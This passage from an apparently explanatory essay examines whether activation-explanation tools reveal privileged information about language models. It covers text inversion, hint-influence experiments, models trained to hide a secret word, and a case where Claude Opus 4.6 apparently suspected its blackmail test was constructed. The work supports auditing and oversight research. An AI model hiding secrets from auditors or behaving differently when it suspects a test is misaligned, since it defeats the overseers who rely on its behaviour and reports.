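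Each of the four explanations gets a perfect score on at least one of the five tests, but none gets a perfect score on all of them. All four only describe what the bits are. A fifth explanation, "The model outputs A," is true, and anyone who has the input can use it to predict the output in all eight cases. But it doesn't rule out any input, so a literal listener's beliefs about the input stay at the prior, 2 bits from the target. Belief matching therefore gives it the same score as an empty explanation.

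A reader who is told "A is 1 and B is 1" gets a perfect belief score without knowing whether the model outputs A, outputs B, or outputs 1 only when both are 1.

### What the transcript already settles

Denamganaï proves a limit on what explanations can add when the conversation itself settles the question, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. Let Y be the answer, T the transcript up to the token in question, h the activation and Z the explanation. Then

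I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

Here I(Y; Z) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Z reveals about Y, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y at the start. The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation. Each step can lose information about Y, but neither can add any, because neither has another source. (The proof assumes that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are independent of the conversation.)

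In the three-bit model, the input and the activation each carry 1 bit about B, but explanations from a writer who reports only A carry none. The input also carries 1 bit about C, but the activation carries none, so no writer can do better than guess C.

A perfect reasoner who has read the transcript therefore learns nothing more about Y from the explanation. An explanation can still help a weaker reader, as it helped Qwen3-8B with the bloggers' ages, but only by making information already in the text easier to use. The line-ups of true and false accounts also tested only facts like Y, so the conversation was bound to be the best evidence.

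The transcript may not settle facts about the model itself. Activations can add information only for a reader who doesn't know the weights, because someone who knew the weights could recompute every activation from the transcript.

Suppose the three-bit model has two versions. The ordinary one stores (A, B, 0), and a version with a hidden habit stores (A, B, 1). Both output A, so their transcripts carry no information about which version is running. If the two are equally likely, a single activation carries 1 bit of information about which one is running.

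### Answering without the activation

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether common tests of activation-reading tools require anything beyond the input text. They studied two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a second model while that model completes a prompt about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a second model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text.

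The tests were six sets of factual questions. For example, the text mentions the United States and the question asks for its currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the second model the text and the question but no activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had a model answer from the reconstructed text alone. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

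| Question | Patchscopes | LIT | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 31 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| A food's country | 21 | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| An athlete's position | 41 | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| An athlete's sport | 73 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| A product's company | 32 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| A star's constellation | 28 | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 38 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

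On average, a model with only the text did as well as LIT and much better than Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, another small model, the text alone scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

LIT did significantly better than the text on both athlete questions for Llama. That could mean the activations added something, but the scoring also favoured LIT, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens and LIT had trained the model to answer briefly.

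These results show that a tool could pass the tests by recovering the text, but they don't prove that the tools work that way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and reports that it explains many apparent successes of activation oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, agree that text inversion makes these tools hard to evaluate.

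Text inversion is a legitimate way to score well when belief matching covers only beliefs about the input. A tool that recovered the input from the activation and summarized it well would deserve its high score, even though it would teach the reader nothing about the model.

### Whose knowledge the explanation reports

The model that writes the explanation also has general knowledge. To find out how much it relies on this knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people, then asked the explaining model about those people using the target's activations. LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when the invented details fitted common associations with each name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. With wholly invented details, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

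They then trained the second model, instead of the target, on the invented biographies. The second model's answers now matched the biographies 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had few possible answers, so some of the matches would be due to chance. But the target had no information about these people, so even the matching answers were false as reports of the information in the target.

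The zeros are harder to interpret. In a related experiment, a probe trained on the target's activations predicted the invented details only 18% to 38% of the time. The activations may have held little of this knowledge in a readable form, so the verbalizer may not be the only cause of the zeros.

The best evidence that activation readers can recover information that isn't in the text comes from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025), which used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle couldn't have learned it from these versions in training, because it was trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

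*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control by running the same text through three such versions of one base model and applying that base model's NLA to each. The answers differ between versions. Since the text is identical, the difference can only come from the activations.

The example with the hidden habit is a case of this. The secret is in the weights, which the reader doesn't know, and the activation contains some information about it. But knowing a model's secret word isn't enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

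### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï tested NLAs on a question of that kind. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. It answered each one without a hint, and then with each of four hints that pointed to a wrong option:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- metadata that listed the answer
- the code of a hidden grading function
- an answer that the prompt described as coming from unauthorized access

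The hints made Qwen choose the suggested option 15 to 35 percentage points more often.

Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint and D when the professor suggests D, so the hint caused the answer D. For comparison, Denamganaï runs the question again with the professor suggesting B, and Qwen still answers B. In both transcripts, the professor suggests a letter and Qwen gives that letter as its answer. A reader would need the run without a hint to tell which answer the hint caused, but no reader sees that run.

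The hint had changed Qwen's answer in 194 cases, each with a matching control. Readers had to decide whether the hint caused the answer or the answer was Qwen's own. Their evidence was an NLA explanation of the activation just before the answer letter.

Hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints often pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the subject could therefore get an AUROC of 0.82 on one of the two question sets, without knowing anything about Qwen, by guessing that every wrong hint had changed the answer. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the readers on only the cases where the hint was wrong.

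A linear probe on the same activations could tell the two kinds of case apart fairly well:

| Model | General knowledge questions | Questions on hazardous topics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.87 | 0.76 |

These are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. Denamganaï chose the position in the text by comparing nine positions on Qwen, which may slightly inflate Qwen's figures. The same position worked even better on Gemma, which was not used to choose it. On general knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong by itself, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, the probe scored 0.84. That figure is based on only 14 questions, and its confidence interval is 0.67 to 0.96.

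The explanations conveyed almost none of this. For either model, no reader gained more than 8% over its score with an explanation of a different prompt, and most of the gains were indistinguishable from zero. Text from the logit lens and an activation oracle was no better. None of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations at that position, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due.

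Denamganaï found that explanations of the hint's last token did echo the hint, but they did so in both kinds of case, so they reflected what Qwen had just read and not how it then used the hint.

A language model given the transcript could identify the hint in it almost perfectly, with a gain of 99%. Its gain also fell sharply when it judged whether the hint had caused the answer, to 17% for Qwen and 4% for Gemma on the cases where every hint was wrong. It may have been judging how persuasive the hint was.

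Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found much the same with opinion questions. Sood asked models each question with and without some pressure, such as a stated preference or a claim about what most people choose, and trained a simple word-based classifier on the NLA explanations. On survey questions, the classifier could predict the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but could predict whether the pressure had changed it with only 0.58 to 0.60. For Qwen, the answer alone predicted that about as well:

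| Pressure | Explanation | Answer alone | Probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| What most people choose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

Explanations scored much better on a different dataset, at 0.83 to 0.92. Sood suspects that this dataset was easier, because it had only 32 distinct claims and the pressure worked in nearly half the trials.

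Sood also added to each explanation a sentence correctly stating whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with a false one. If that holds for other wordings, the reconstruction reward does not train the verbalizer to report whether an influence mattered.

Both experiments covered only one position per prompt, so explanations at other positions might mention the influence. A probe trained for exactly this question also has an unfair advantage over a text that has to cover everything. Still, an auditor who relied on these explanations would have missed a fact about the model that its activations contained.

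### Changing what the reader should believe

A supporter of belief matching can accept all of this and reply that the criterion doesn't have to be about inputs. Andreas and colleagues compared beliefs about the speaker's situation because their players needed to know it. An auditor could instead compare beliefs about a fact y about the model's processing, such as whether the hint caused the answer. A faithful explanation would give the reader the probabilities for y that the evidence supports.

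This removes the reward for copying. In the three-bit model, if a reader thinks outputs A and B are equally likely, a perfect copy of the input leaves the reader at 50% for each.

The activation also leaves the reader at 50%, because it would be (1, 1) in either case. By the new standard, a writer who sees only this activation and states that the model outputs A is guessing, just like the writer who guesses C, even though the statement is true. The writer needs more evidence. If a researcher sets the stored A to 0 and the output flips, the target posterior for "the model outputs A" becomes 100%.

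So this version of belief matching needs something like causal intervention to establish what is true. It then measures whether the explanation gets that truth across to a reader, which intervention by itself doesn't do. Log loss or Brier loss can again stand in for a calculated target, but only if researchers know the true value of y in each test case. There are several ways to get it:

- **Rerun the model with a change.** The hint experiment did this, and so did CHIVE. Anthropic uses the measured effects of CHIVE's prompt edits as labels, but doesn't treat the investigator's written explanations as ground truth. A rerun establishes that something mattered, though not the steps by which it did.
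- **Build a model that works in a known way.** Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to contain known circuits. Here researchers know the steps too, but a tool that succeeds on these models may fail on a large one.
- **Cause the internal state.** *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes injecting representations of known concepts into a model's activations. Denamganaï suggests steering a model towards different personas while leaving the transcript unchanged. A reader with only the transcript would then score at chance, so anyone who did better would have learned something from the activation. The researchers would have to confirm that the steering produced the intended state, and that the activations still resembled natural ones.
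- **Use the results of other interpretability methods.** *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes this approach. It provides plenty of labels, but any errors in those methods become errors in the labels.

It is also unclear why anyone needs the explanation when the label comes from rerunning the model, since the rerun has already given the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that report on themselves. Some of what looks like privileged access is information that an outside observer could work out by sampling the model's choices repeatedly, though not from a single conversation. The explanation is still useful if reruns are too slow or expensive to do for every answer, and testing it on cases with known answers can show whether to trust it on the rest.

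That last step is hardest for plans and intentions, which auditors most want to know about. When an NLA explanation suggested that Opus 4.6 thought its blackmail test was a constructed scenario, nobody had an independent record of what Opus suspected. Researchers could induce the same suspicion in other runs and check whether it appears in the explanations, but they would have to assume that a suspicion Opus formed by itself is represented the same way inside the model as one they induced.
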